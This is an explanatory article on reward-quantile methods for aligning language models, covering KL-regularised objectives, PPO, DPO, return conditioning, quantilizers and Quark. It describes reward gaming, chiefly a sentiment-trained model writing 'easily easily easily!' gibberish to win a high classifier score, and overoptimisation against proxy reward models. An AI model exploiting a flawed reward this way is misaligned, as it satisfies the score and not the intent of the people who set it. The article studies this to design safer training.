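# Reward-quantile methods for aligning language models

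## Background: training a language model on a reward

Reward-quantile methods are a family of techniques for fine-tuning language models. A model writes many outputs, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called its reward. Training then uses the reward's rank among the others (top fifth, bottom fifth, higher than 80 per cent of the rest), whereas most methods use the reward itself. Researchers published the main examples between 2022 and 2025 as alternatives to the reinforcement learning algorithms that laboratories commonly use for the same purpose. Reward-quantile methods borrow much of the notation and mathematics of those algorithms, so this section first explains how training on a reward usually works.

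### Policy, reference model and reward

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response, written π(y | x). In reinforcement learning, a rule that chooses actions is called a *policy*. Here the policy π is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. Training usually starts from a model that can already follow instructions, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the *reference model*, π_ref.

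The *reward* r(x, y) is one number for a whole response. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) lists its possible sources: human judgements, a model trained on such judgements, another language model acting as a judge, fixed rules, or tools such as a compiler. Some systems also score the intermediate steps of an answer, but the methods covered here score only the response as a whole.

Rewards based on human judgement have no natural scale. In early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people could not give consistent, fine-grained absolute scores. They instead asked labellers to pick the best of four responses, and fitted a reward model to the picks. These picks give information only about differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and a score alone is not enough to judge whether a response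 is good. The team rescaled the reward model's output to mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference model's responses.

### The objective and its KL term

The obvious goal is to maximize the expected reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy for this goal puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward, because one or more responses would still score highest.

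In practice the reward is imperfect, which makes the result worse. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier's score as the reward and no other constraint. The model produced strings of words such as "easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97 per cent positive. The output was still gibberish when they added a bonus for randomness.

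The standard remedy charges the policy for moving away from the reference model:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E is taken over prompts and responses sampled from the policy. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty.

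Suppose a prompt asks for a cheerful sentence and only three responses are possible. The last two columns give the policy that maximises the objective at two values of β.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dull sentence | 0.700 | 0 | 0.239 | under 0.001 |
| Cheerful sentence | 0.299 | 2 | 0.754 | 0.013 |
| Cheerful gibberish | 0.001 | 3 | 0.007 | 0.987 |

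A policy that always writes gibberish has the highest expected reward, 3. At β = 1 its KL penalty is log(1/0.001), about 6.9, which brings its total to −3.9. Always writing the cheerful sentence gives 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, leaving the reference model unchanged gives 0.6, and the mixture in the table gives about 1.07, the highest value possible. At β = 0.1 the gibberish policy's penalty is only 0.69, and its total is close to the optimum. The KL term therefore protects against a bad reward only when β is large enough for the scale of the rewards.

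*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty: it keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) provides evidence for the first. In its experiment, a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, and policies were trained against an imperfect proxy of it. As the policies moved away from their starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as this second regime, in which true reward falls as proxy reward rises. Yet in the 2022 experiment, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given KL distance. The experiment therefore supports monitoring the distance more strongly than it supports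 using the penalty to limit it.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, gives the usual names. With the reference model fixed, KL(π_ref ‖ π) is the *forward* divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the *reverse* divergence, which averages over the policy's responses. The objective above uses the reverse divergence.

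If a policy always writes the cheerful sentence, its reverse KL is 1.2, because reverse KL averages only over responses the policy writes. Its forward KL is infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to the dull sentence, which the reference model writes 70 per cent of the time. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, works through this asymmetry formally. The literature calls forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, though Amos describes these only as tendencies that appear when a model is not flexible enough to match its target.

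The better direction depends on the task. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares both as penalties for training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematics. Reverse KL did better, and the paper suggests that forward KL kept the output too random for mathematics. Korbak and colleagues note that ordinary supervised training on a set of texts, which has no added penalty, also minimises a forward KL divergence, from the distribution of the texts to the model.

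### The optimal policy, and the trouble with Z

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation, which Rafailov and colleagues give in full, takes only a few steps. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, for each prompt, of

E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Now define a new distribution

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over every possible response. This sum, the *partition function*, makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives log π_opt = log π_ref + r/β − log Z, and substituting this into the expression above leaves

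KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x)

Z does not depend on π, so changing π affects only the first term. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two arguments are equal, so the best policy is π_opt. In the example at β = 1, the product for the cheerful sentence is 0.299 · e² = 2.21. The three products sum to Z = 2.93, so the sentence's probability under π_opt is 2.21/2.93 = 0.754, as shown in the table.

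Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to the whole sequence of states an agent passes through. Two properties of the formula will matter for quantiles. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt does not change the result, because Z cancels it. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

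The formula describes the best of all possible distributions, but training may not reach it. Ziegler and colleagues estimated this optimum for a small model on their sentiment task. After two million sampled continuations, their trained policies were still well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap.

π_opt is hard to compute because Z is a sum over every possible response. The model in Ziegler and colleagues' main experiments had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its continuations in the sentiment task ran to 24 tokens, which makes more than 10¹¹² possible responses. Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so it can be estimated by sampling, but the exponential lets rare high rewards dominate the average. At β = 0.1 in the example, the gibberish contributes nearly 99 per cent of Z but appears only once in a thousand samples. A hundred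 samples will miss it nine times in ten, and the estimate of Z will then be about 75 times too small. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate at β = 0.1 takes around 10⁴⁰ samples.

### Two ways round: PPO and DPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) avoids Z by improving the policy in small steps. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. For text, the policy writes a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, predicts how much reward to expect from each point in a response, and the *advantage* Â of a token measures how far the outcome exceeded that prediction. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers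 the rest, which is called a *policy gradient* update. PPO makes several passes over each batch. To keep those passes from changing the policy too much, it tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the batch was drawn, and maximises the average of min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â ). With ε = 0.2, changing a token's probability by more than 20 per cent in the favoured direction does not increase the objective further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and the best run 1, clipping at that value averaged 0.82, while placing no limit on the steps averaged −0.39. Clipping only keeps the policy close to its own last version. To keep it close to the reference model as well, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, so that PPO maximises r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ).

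A newer, related algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), drops the value model and compares each response with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) describes GRPO as the predominant algorithm for training models to reason. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, where it applies to each token separately. This changes the training signal, because a penalty in the reward counts the divergence of all later tokens against each token, and the per-token penalty does not.

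Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, fits the closed-form solution directly. Rearranging the formula for π_opt gives r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of a rejected response y_l from that of a preferred response y_w. A common model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, needs only this difference: it puts the probability that people prefer y_w at σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where the logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Putting the trained policy in place of π_opt yields the loss

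L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

Training with DPO needs only a fixed set of labelled pairs, with no reward model and no sampling. Pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order get more weight. However, DPO learns only from comparisons. Matrenok and colleagues object that both responses in a pair can be better than anything the policy now writes, and the loss still tries to separate them. DPO also reduces a score that is meaningful by itself, such as the share of tests a program passes, to "better" or "worse".

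### Quantiles, and what ranking discards

A quantile is a cut-point in a sorted set of numbers. For example, 80 per cent of a set of scores are at or below its 0.8 quantile. The *quantile reward* reverses this by converting a score into the share of scores at or below it. Matrenok and colleagues define it as the probability that a response drawn from the reference model for the same prompt scores no higher than the response being scored. Five reference responses are enough to illustrate the conversion, if we estimate the shares from those five alone.

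| Response | Reward | Quantile reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| E | 9.0 | 1.0 |

A coarser version sorts samples by score into K equal-sized *quantile groups* and records only each sample's group. With K = 5, each of these responses is in its own group.

The right-hand column keeps the order of the rewards and little else. C and D differ by 0.1 and D and E by 8.5, but both gaps become 0.2. The column would be the same if E had scored 0.6. It would also be the same if every reward were multiplied by a hundred or increased by fifty, so it doesn't show whether the five responses are all excellent or all dreadful.

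These losses do not matter equally under the KL-regularised objective. Losing the overall level of a prompt's rewards has no effect, because that level never affected the optimal policy. Discarding the units fixes the scale on which β operates for each prompt. The only real loss is the relative size of the gaps between rewards, and it changes which policy is optimal. In the cheerful-sentence example, the quantile rewards are 0.7, 0.999 and 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces gibberish 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 98.7 per cent under the raw rewards, and the cheerful sentence 89 per cent of the time. Ranking would also hold back a rare response that deserved its high score, so whether it helps depends on how far one trusts the reward model's highest scores.

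Training methods use ranks either as labels or as numbers in the loss. Quark (2022) labels each response with a token for its quantile group. The model learns to write responses from each group after seeing that group's token, and is later given the top group's token. Best-of-n distillation (2024) uses the rank in the loss as a weight on each response, while QRPO, the method of Matrenok and colleagues, uses it as a regression target.

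## Conditioning a model on the reward it should reach, 2016 to 2022

Labelling behaviour with its reward comes from research on simulated robots and video games. Researchers wanted to replace reinforcement learning with supervised learning, which is more stable but needs examples of correct behaviour. Even an agent that performs badly can supply these, because a mediocre attempt is a correct example of how to earn a mediocre reward. Researchers can therefore label every past attempt with the reward it earned, train a model to predict the behaviour from the situation and the label, and then give the trained model a high label. *RvS* (2021) groups the many versions of this method under the name "reinforcement learning via supervised learning".

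### Rewards as commands

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) makes reward an input, in commands such as "get so much reward within so much time", whereas standard algorithms learn to predict it. Two processes run in parallel. The first acts under an ambitious command, such as to collect twice the highest total so far. The second takes every stretch between two time steps in the record, adds up its reward, and trains the network to repeat the action that began the stretch when the command names that total and length. A trial of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches. Schmidhuber also proposed a command to get *more than* a stated reward, trained on stretches that exceeded it. A top quantile group resembles this command because its members share a minimum score and may differ above it.

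Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) developed a closely related method at the same time, in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. Their algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Draw a target reward from a distribution of targets.
2. Let the policy act with that target as an extra input.
3. Label the attempt with the reward it actually earned, whatever the target was, and store it.
4. Train the policy to predict the stored actions from their situations and labels.
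5. Shift the distribution of targets towards the highest rewards seen so far.

They derived the method from an objective much like the KL-regularised one: maximise the expected reward while limiting the KL divergence from the policy μ that collected the data. Write τ for the full record of an attempt and R for its total reward, or *return*. The solution has the same exponential form as π_opt:

p(τ, R) ∝ p_μ(τ, R) · exp(R/β)

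The exponential depends only on R, so the formula separates into two factors. Among attempts with a given return, the probabilities stay as they were in the data, and supervised learning can copy them without weighting. The returns follow p(R) ∝ p_μ(R) · exp(R/β), so all the improvement comes from conditioning on higher returns, and β sets how much higher. The KL constraint limits the distance from the policy that collected the data. That policy changes from round to round, so the loop does not keep the model close to its starting point.

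On every benchmark task, labelling actions with their advantage worked better than labelling them with their return. An advantage is relative to the situation, much as a per-prompt rank is relative to the prompt. Kumar and colleagues had to let the target multiply the network's inner layers so that the target would affect the network's output. On a simulated moon landing, the advantage version scored 238, against about 150 for upside-down reinforcement learning. It matched or beat PPO across the benchmarks but remained behind the best algorithms of the time.

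### Rewards as tokens

A language model can take such a label as text. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained *CTRL*, a 1.63-billion-parameter model, on sequences that each began with a *control code* naming the source, such as Wikipedia or a particular Reddit forum. Product reviews also included their star ratings. The model praises a hair product when given the review code and a rating of 5.0, and complains about a flimsy phone case when the rating is 1.0. The ratings measure how much the reviewer liked the product, so asking for 5.0 produces a more positive review, not a better-written one. The same method would work equally well with a score for the text itself.

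*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) applied the same kind of sequence model to control tasks. Each step of an attempt becomes three tokens: the *return-to-go* (the sum of rewards from that step to the end), the state and the action. A GPT-style model learns to predict the actions. At test time the user supplies the desired return, and after each action the program subtracts the reward just received from the target. When a text response gets a single score at the end, there are no earlier rewards to subtract, so one label at the start is enough.

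The Decision Transformer has no value model, policy gradient or KL penalty. Chen and colleagues conjectured that it needs no penalty because it never optimises against a learned function, whose errors it might exploit. That argument weakens when a reward model supplies the labels, since the labels then contain the reward model's errors.

The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on nine datasets of simulated robot movement, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a strong conventional algorithm for fixed datasets, averaged 63.9, and plain imitation of all the data averaged 46.4. On four Atari games, the Decision Transformer matched or beat CQL on three but scored 15 to CQL's 104 on Qbert.

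Chen and colleagues also tested a cruder alternative, imitating only the best attempts. On the robot tasks, where data were plentiful, imitating the best 10 per cent did as well as the Decision Transformer (56.7 against 56.1 on the datasets used for this comparison). On Atari, where they used only 1 per cent of the available data, imitation did far worse, scoring 28.5 against 267.5 on Breakout and 2.5 against 106.1 on Pong. Their explanation was that poor attempts still help the model to generalise. This is the main argument for training on every quantile group even when only the top one will be used.

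With numerical labels, a model can be conditioned on a higher return than any in its training data. On some games, such as Seaquest, the Decision Transformer sometimes extrapolated successfully when given such a target. Quantile labels stop at the top group, so going further requires new samples.

### The ideal case, by Bayes' rule

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a conditioned model learns a distribution that one can write down exactly. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) do so for returns in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* The version for quantile groups takes one prompt x, draws many responses from the reference model and sorts them by reward into K equal groups. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a response, given that it belongs to the top group:

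π(y | x, top) = π_ref(y | x) · P(top | x, y) / P(top | x)

The denominator is 1/K, because the groups are equal in size. If the scorer always gives the same response the same score, and no ties straddle the cut-off, then P(top | x, y) is 1 for responses above the cut-off and 0 for the rest. Hence

π(y | x, top) = K · π_ref(y | x) above the cut-off, and 0 below it

The policy is the reference distribution restricted to the 1/K of responses with the highest reward. These responses keep their relative probabilities, so the policy retains whatever variety they have.

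For every response this policy can write, the ratio π/π_ref equals K, so the average of its logarithm, the reverse KL divergence, is log K. This is 1.6 for five groups, 3.0 for twenty and 4.6 for a hundred. Choosing K therefore fixes the reverse divergence in advance, whatever the units of the reward. The forward divergence is infinite. Sampling from the new policy, sorting again and conditioning again would leave the best 1/K² of the original distribution and raise the reverse divergence to 2 log K.

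If all prompts share one cut-off, the KL divergence from the reference model for a prompt x becomes −log P(top | x). This is small for prompts on which the reference model usually scores well and large for the others. For example, it is 6.9 nats for a prompt whose responses reach the top group once in a thousand samples.

Bayes' rule also holds token by token. The conditioned probability of the next token is the reference probability times P(top | text so far, with the token) / P(top | text so far). A model can learn this probability through ordinary next-token training on labelled responses, without a separate model to estimate the chance of success.

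### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor arrived at the same distribution from a concern about safety. Her paper "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization" appeared at a 2016 workshop on AI, ethics and society. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* restates her definition. A *quantilizer* takes a base distribution of outputs that people consider normal, ranks those outputs, and returns a random one from the top fraction q. If the base is the reference model and q = 1/K, the quantilizer is the conditioned policy described above.

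The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, published her reasoning in *New paper* (2015). A maximiser can find unintended solutions when its utility function leaves out things its operators care about. Her example is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer limits such damage because it makes no output more than K times as likely as under the base distribution. If one base output in a million is catastrophic, at most K in a million of the quantilizer's outputs will be, however high their utility.

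In the cheerful-sentence example, conditioning on the best fifth raises the share of gibberish only from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, whereas the KL-regularised optimum at β = 0.1 is 98.7 per cent gibberish. But conditioning on the best thousandth produces only gibberish.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer has little advantage over its base model, since any increase in its power also makes it more dangerous. The factor K does limit useful and harmful outputs alike, so an excellent response that the base model writes once in a million samples becomes at most K times as likely. Quantilizing is still worthwhile where useful outputs are fairly common in the base distribution and harmful ones are very rare. The post also objects to the computation required, since drawing from the top 1/K by trial and error takes about K samples. A model trained to write responses from the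 top 1/K needs only one sample, though it matches the ideal distribution only approximately.

### What the data must contain

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of the return it is asked for. Their bound assumes that the target falls by each reward received, as in the Decision Transformer, and that the data are unlimited. For an attempt of H steps, the expected shortfall is then at most

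ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Here α measures *return coverage*. From every starting point, the requested return must occur in the data with probability at least α. The number ε is the probability that an action has something other than its usual result. In a fully deterministic setting, ε is zero and the policy achieves the requested return.

Coverage matters even more with finite data, because the error from imperfect training also grows with 1/α. In one deterministic example, a model needs on the order of 10^(H/2) samples to learn to beat the data, because attempts with a high enough total reward are that rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw the same weakness in a simulation where a point had to reach a goal on a plane. Return conditioning worked when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, but failed when a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, because random attempts then almost never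 earned a positive total.

Conventional algorithms cope better because they learn the value of each state separately and can combine good parts of different attempts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the lack of this "trajectory stitching" the central limitation of Decision Transformers. This limitation matters less for text, where the state is the whole text so far. Two responses share a state only while they are word-for-word identical, so there is little opportunity to combine parts of them.

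With K quantile groups, one response in K is always in the top group for its prompt, whereas a fixed target reward such as 0.95 may never occur. But the top group may contain no good responses. If the reference model solves a mathematics problem once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 100 samples will contain no solution 99% of the time, and the top label will then go to wrong answers.

### Conditioning on luck

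The other condition, near-determinism, fails when the same response can receive different scores. P(top | x, y) then lies between 0 and 1, and a response can enter the top group by luck.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. Answer A always scores 0.6. Answer B scores 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so its mean is 0.1. The reference model writes each half the time. Of 1,000 samples, 500 are A, 50 are B with a score of 1, and 450 are B with a score of 0. The best 5 per cent are the 50 Bs that scored 1, and a model conditioned on that group always answers B.

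| Samples in the top group | Share of B in the group | Mean reward after conditioning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 50% | 0.35 |
| Best 50% | 10% | 0.55 |
| Best 20% | 25% | 0.475 |
| Best 10% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Best 5% | 100% | 0.10 |

A finer cut makes the policy worse here, and at 5 per cent it does much worse than the reference model. More data would not help, since the proportions would stay the same. The KL divergence does not reveal the problem either. Moving from B half the time to B every time gives a divergence of only log 2, or 0.7, while selecting one sample in twenty should give log 20, or 3.0. The difference of log 10 corresponds to B's one-in-ten chance of a high score, which the policy cannot reproduce.

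Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built a similar gambling task for *You Can't Count on Luck*. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A Decision Transformer asked for a return of 1 averaged −0.02, because it had learned from winning gambles that gambling was a good way to get 1. In Connect Four, against an opponent that moved partly at random, it scored 0.80 out of a possible 1.

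When every score is 0 or 1, conditioning on success cannot lower the average score, because it reweights each response in proportion to its success rate. The resulting policy can still fall short of the best one. In an example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers added, a good action makes up 10 per cent of the data and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while a bad action makes up 90 per cent of the data and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Each accounts for half of the successes, so the conditioned policy takes the good action only half the time.

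The remedy is to label behaviour with its average result. Schmidhuber had already suggested that commands in random environments should be expected rewards. Paster and colleagues trained a network to sort attempts into clusters that are independent of the chance events, and labelled each attempt with its cluster's average return. This raised the scores to 1.0 on the gambling task and 0.99 in Connect Four.

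A language model's random sampling does no harm, because the response records every token chosen. Chance affects the reward only after the response is complete. Human raters disagree, a language model acting as judge may give a different score on a second run, and some software tests pass intermittently. Paster and colleagues list conversation among naturally random tasks, and a reward that depends on a user's next reply has the same problem. Scoring each response several times and ranking the averages helps if the errors are independent. In the example above, scoring each response twice reduces B's share of the best 5 per cent from 100 per cent to 10 per cent, and scoring it four times reduces that share to under 4 per cent.

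Fixed classifiers, reward models with frozen weights and reliable test suites give the same text the same score every time, so luck doesn't affect the score and the top-1/K formula holds exactly. They can still overrate a response, but they will do so on every run, so averaging will not correct the error.

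## Quark: sorting samples into quantile groups, 2022

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) draws new samples during training so that the model can improve beyond the top group of a fixed set. The name stands for "Quantized Reward Konditioning". The team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to rid GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, of toxic language, unwanted sentiment and repetition. A classifier can detect these faults in a finished text, but its score does not show which tokens to change. Quark needs only the score, so the classifier can be a commercial service whose workings are hidden.

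### The algorithm

Quark takes a pretrained model, a set of training prompts, a reward function, a number of groups K and a KL coefficient β. It then runs as follows:

1. **Start the pool.** Copy the pretrained model. The copy becomes the policy, and the original stays frozen as the reference model. Sample a response to every prompt from the reference model, score it, and store prompt, response and score in a data pool. An existing dataset of prompts and responses can also fill the pool.
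2. **Sort.** Rank the whole pool by reward and cut it into K groups of equal size. Each group has its own reward token, from r₁ for the lowest to r_K for the highest.
3. **Train.** Draw batches from all the groups, put each sample's reward token in front of its prompt, and raise the likelihood of the response, subject to a KL penalty.
4. **Explore.** Put r_K in front of every training prompt, sample a new response to each from the current policy, score the responses and add them to the pool.
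5. **Repeat** from step 2.

At test time the user puts r_K in front of the prompt. (The published pseudocode places exploration at the start of each round. This matters only in the first round, when r_K is still untrained.)

For the toxicity task, Lu and colleagues used five groups and made 8,000 updates on batches of 128 samples. They explored 16 times, or about once every 500 updates.

The reward tokens are K new entries in the model's vocabulary. Like any other token, each has an embedding, a vector of numbers that the network receives as input and that training adjusts. The network never receives the score itself. At the start, r₅ has no learned meaning, and the model comes to associate it with high reward only because high-scoring responses follow it in the training data.

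### The loss

In the notation used so far, training maximises

E_k E_(x,y)∼D^k [ log π(y | x, r_k) − β Σ_t KL( π_ref(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, y_<t, r_k) ) ]

Here k is a group number drawn uniformly from 1 to K, D^k is the set of samples from the pool in that group, and y_<t is the part of the response before token t. The first term is the ordinary next-token training objective on the response, given the prompt and the reward token. The second compares the two models' next-token probabilities at every position. The reference model is given the same text without the reward token.

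Because the groups are equal in size and equally likely, every sample in the pool has the same weight. A response's reward determines only which token precedes it.

The loss therefore also raises the likelihood of the worst samples when the policy is conditioned on r₁. PPO would directly lower the probability of a toxic response, whereas Quark trains the policy to write it after a token not intended for use. The trained model can then produce toxic text when given that token. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the embeddings of the low groups' tokens before releasing such a model, which they expect to reduce the risk but not remove it.

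### One round by hand

Suppose there are six training prompts, three harmless and three hostile, and a reward that runs from 0 (toxic) to 1 (not toxic). K is 3, and the scores are invented.

| Prompt | First response: reward | Its group, round 1 | Its group, round 2 | New response: reward | Its group, round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The garden was" | 0.90 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 3 |
| "We took the train" | 0.80 | 3 | 2 | 0.92 | 3 |
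| "My old teacher" | 0.70 | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 3 |
| "Those idiots should" | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 0.65 | 2 |
| "I hate people who" | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 2 |
| "What a stupid" | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |

Sorting the first six responses by score gives three groups of two. The responses that scored 0.80 and 0.90 get r₃, those that scored 0.50 and 0.70 get r₂, and the last two get r₁. The policy trains on all six responses, each preceded by its group's token. Exploration then puts r₃ in front of all six prompts, including the four whose first responses were in lower groups. In this example, the new responses have an average score of 0.73, up from 0.55.

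The pool now holds twelve responses, so each group holds four. The lowest reward in the top group has risen from 0.80 to 0.85, and the lowest in the middle group from 0.50 to 0.60. The first response to "We took the train" has the same score as before but has dropped from the top group to the middle one, so in the next round the policy will train to write it after r₂. As better samples arrive, a response needs a higher reward to get the top token. Better samples are not guaranteed, however. If all six new responses had scored below 0.50, the top group's lowest reward would have fallen to 0.50.

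An idealised case shows roughly how fast the top group narrows. It assumes one prompt, a very large pool, a policy that fits its data perfectly and no KL penalty. With K = 3, the first top group covers the best third of the reference model's responses. If the pool starts with N samples, exploration adds N more, all from that best third. The best third then contains 4N/3 samples, made up of the N new ones and N/3 of the old ones. The top third of the doubled pool is 2N/3 samples, half as many, so the second top group covers the best sixth of the reference model's responses. The next three top groups cover the best tenth, fifteenth and twenty-first.

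If Quark discarded its old samples every time, five sortings would take the same policy to the best 1 in 243 of the reference model's responses. Its reverse KL from the reference model would be 5.5, against 3.0 with the old samples kept. Keeping the old samples therefore slows the policy's departure from the reference model, separately from the KL penalty, but does not stop it. With five groups and sixteen sortings, the ideal top group covers only the best 1 in 4,845.

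### The KL term

Quark's penalty is a forward KL divergence, computed exactly at each position by summing over the whole vocabulary. PPO's reward penalty is an estimate of the reverse KL, based only on the tokens the policy sampled.

Three possible next tokens are enough to show the difference.

| Next token | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "fine" | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
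| "great" | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| "zxq" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 2.62 | 0.64 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 1.15 | 1.61 |

Forward KL is high when a policy rarely writes what the reference model would write. Policy A has almost stopped writing the reference model's most likely word, so its forward KL is four times policy B's. Reverse KL is high when a policy often writes what the reference model would be unlikely to write. Policy B writes a nonsense string half the time, so its reverse KL is higher than policy A's.

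The table also shows why a sampled penalty is noisy. For policy B, one draw gives a penalty of −0.69, −0.66 or 3.91, depending on the token, while the average over draws is 1.61. Quark avoids this noise by summing over the vocabulary. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may make the optimisation easier, and they compared the exact penalty with a sampled one.

A short derivation shows what β does in Quark. The forward KL at one position equals a constant minus Σ_v π_ref(v) log π(v), where v runs over the vocabulary. Both terms of the loss are therefore log-likelihoods, the first of tokens from the pool and the second of tokens that the reference model would have written. Write q_k(v) for the frequency with which token v comes next in group k after a given piece of text. The policy that maximises the loss at that point is

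π(v | r_k) = ( q_k(v) + β π_ref(v) ) / (1 + β)

which is a weighted average of the group and the reference model. At β = 0.05, the value used for toxicity, the group has about 95 per cent of the weight. If the reference model writes an insult with probability 0.10 and the top group never does, the best policy still writes it with probability 0.0048.

The penalty therefore keeps each token's probability at or above β/(1 + β) times its reference probability, but barely limits how high it can rise. If the classifier overrates a nonsense string, that string can fill the top group, and its probability under the formula can then rise to about 0.95. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the reward, so the same β has the same effect whatever the units of the score.

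The divergence is exact only at each individual position. The divergence between two distributions over whole responses would average over text generated by the reference model, but Quark takes its positions from the pool. After the first round, much of the pool is text generated by the policy. Even in the first round, the penalty under r_K covers only text from the top group.

The sample code in the paper's appendix does not match the formula. It calls a function from PyTorch, a neural network library, and passes the reference model's log-probabilities first and the policy's second. Under PyTorch's definition of *KLDivLoss*, that order gives KL(π ‖ π_ref), the reverse divergence, at each position. The code also uses the function's default setting, which averages over the vocabulary where the formula sums. According to PyTorch's documentation, this default does not return the true KL value.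 With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it would shrink a coefficient of 0.05 to about one millionth. Anyone who copies the code will therefore train with the wrong divergence and almost no penalty. Lu and colleagues present it as a simplified illustration and ran a batched version themselves, so the mismatch does not show which direction their experiments used.

### Ranking across prompts

Quark sorts the whole pool together, so each response is ranked against responses to other prompts. In the worked example, the new response to "Those idiots should" scores 0.65, the best so far for any hostile prompt, and goes into the middle group. The worse of the two responses to "We took the train" is in the same group, so both get the label r₂. When given r₂, the policy therefore learns to answer hostile prompts well and harmless prompts poorly.

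The top group in round 2 contains no hostile prompts. The policy therefore never trains on r₃ followed by a hostile prompt, although it will receive that combination from users at test time. It has to generalise from r₃ on prompts about gardens and trains. The KL penalty doesn't cover the combination either, because the loss computes it only on samples paired with their own group's token. Only exploration pairs r₃ with hostile prompts. Training will then cover the combination only if the policy generalises well enough for some of the new responses to enter the top group.

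Ranking across prompts can also hide which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Every new response in the table scores higher than the old one, but both responses to "The garden was" are in the top group and both responses to "What a stupid" are in the bottom group, so the labels don't distinguish old from new for either prompt. In the extreme case, K = 2, easy and hard prompts are equally common, every response to an easy prompt scores above 0.5, and every response to a hard prompt scores below it. The reward token would then indicate only whether the prompt was hard, and training on it would not teach the policy to write better responses to either kind of prompt.

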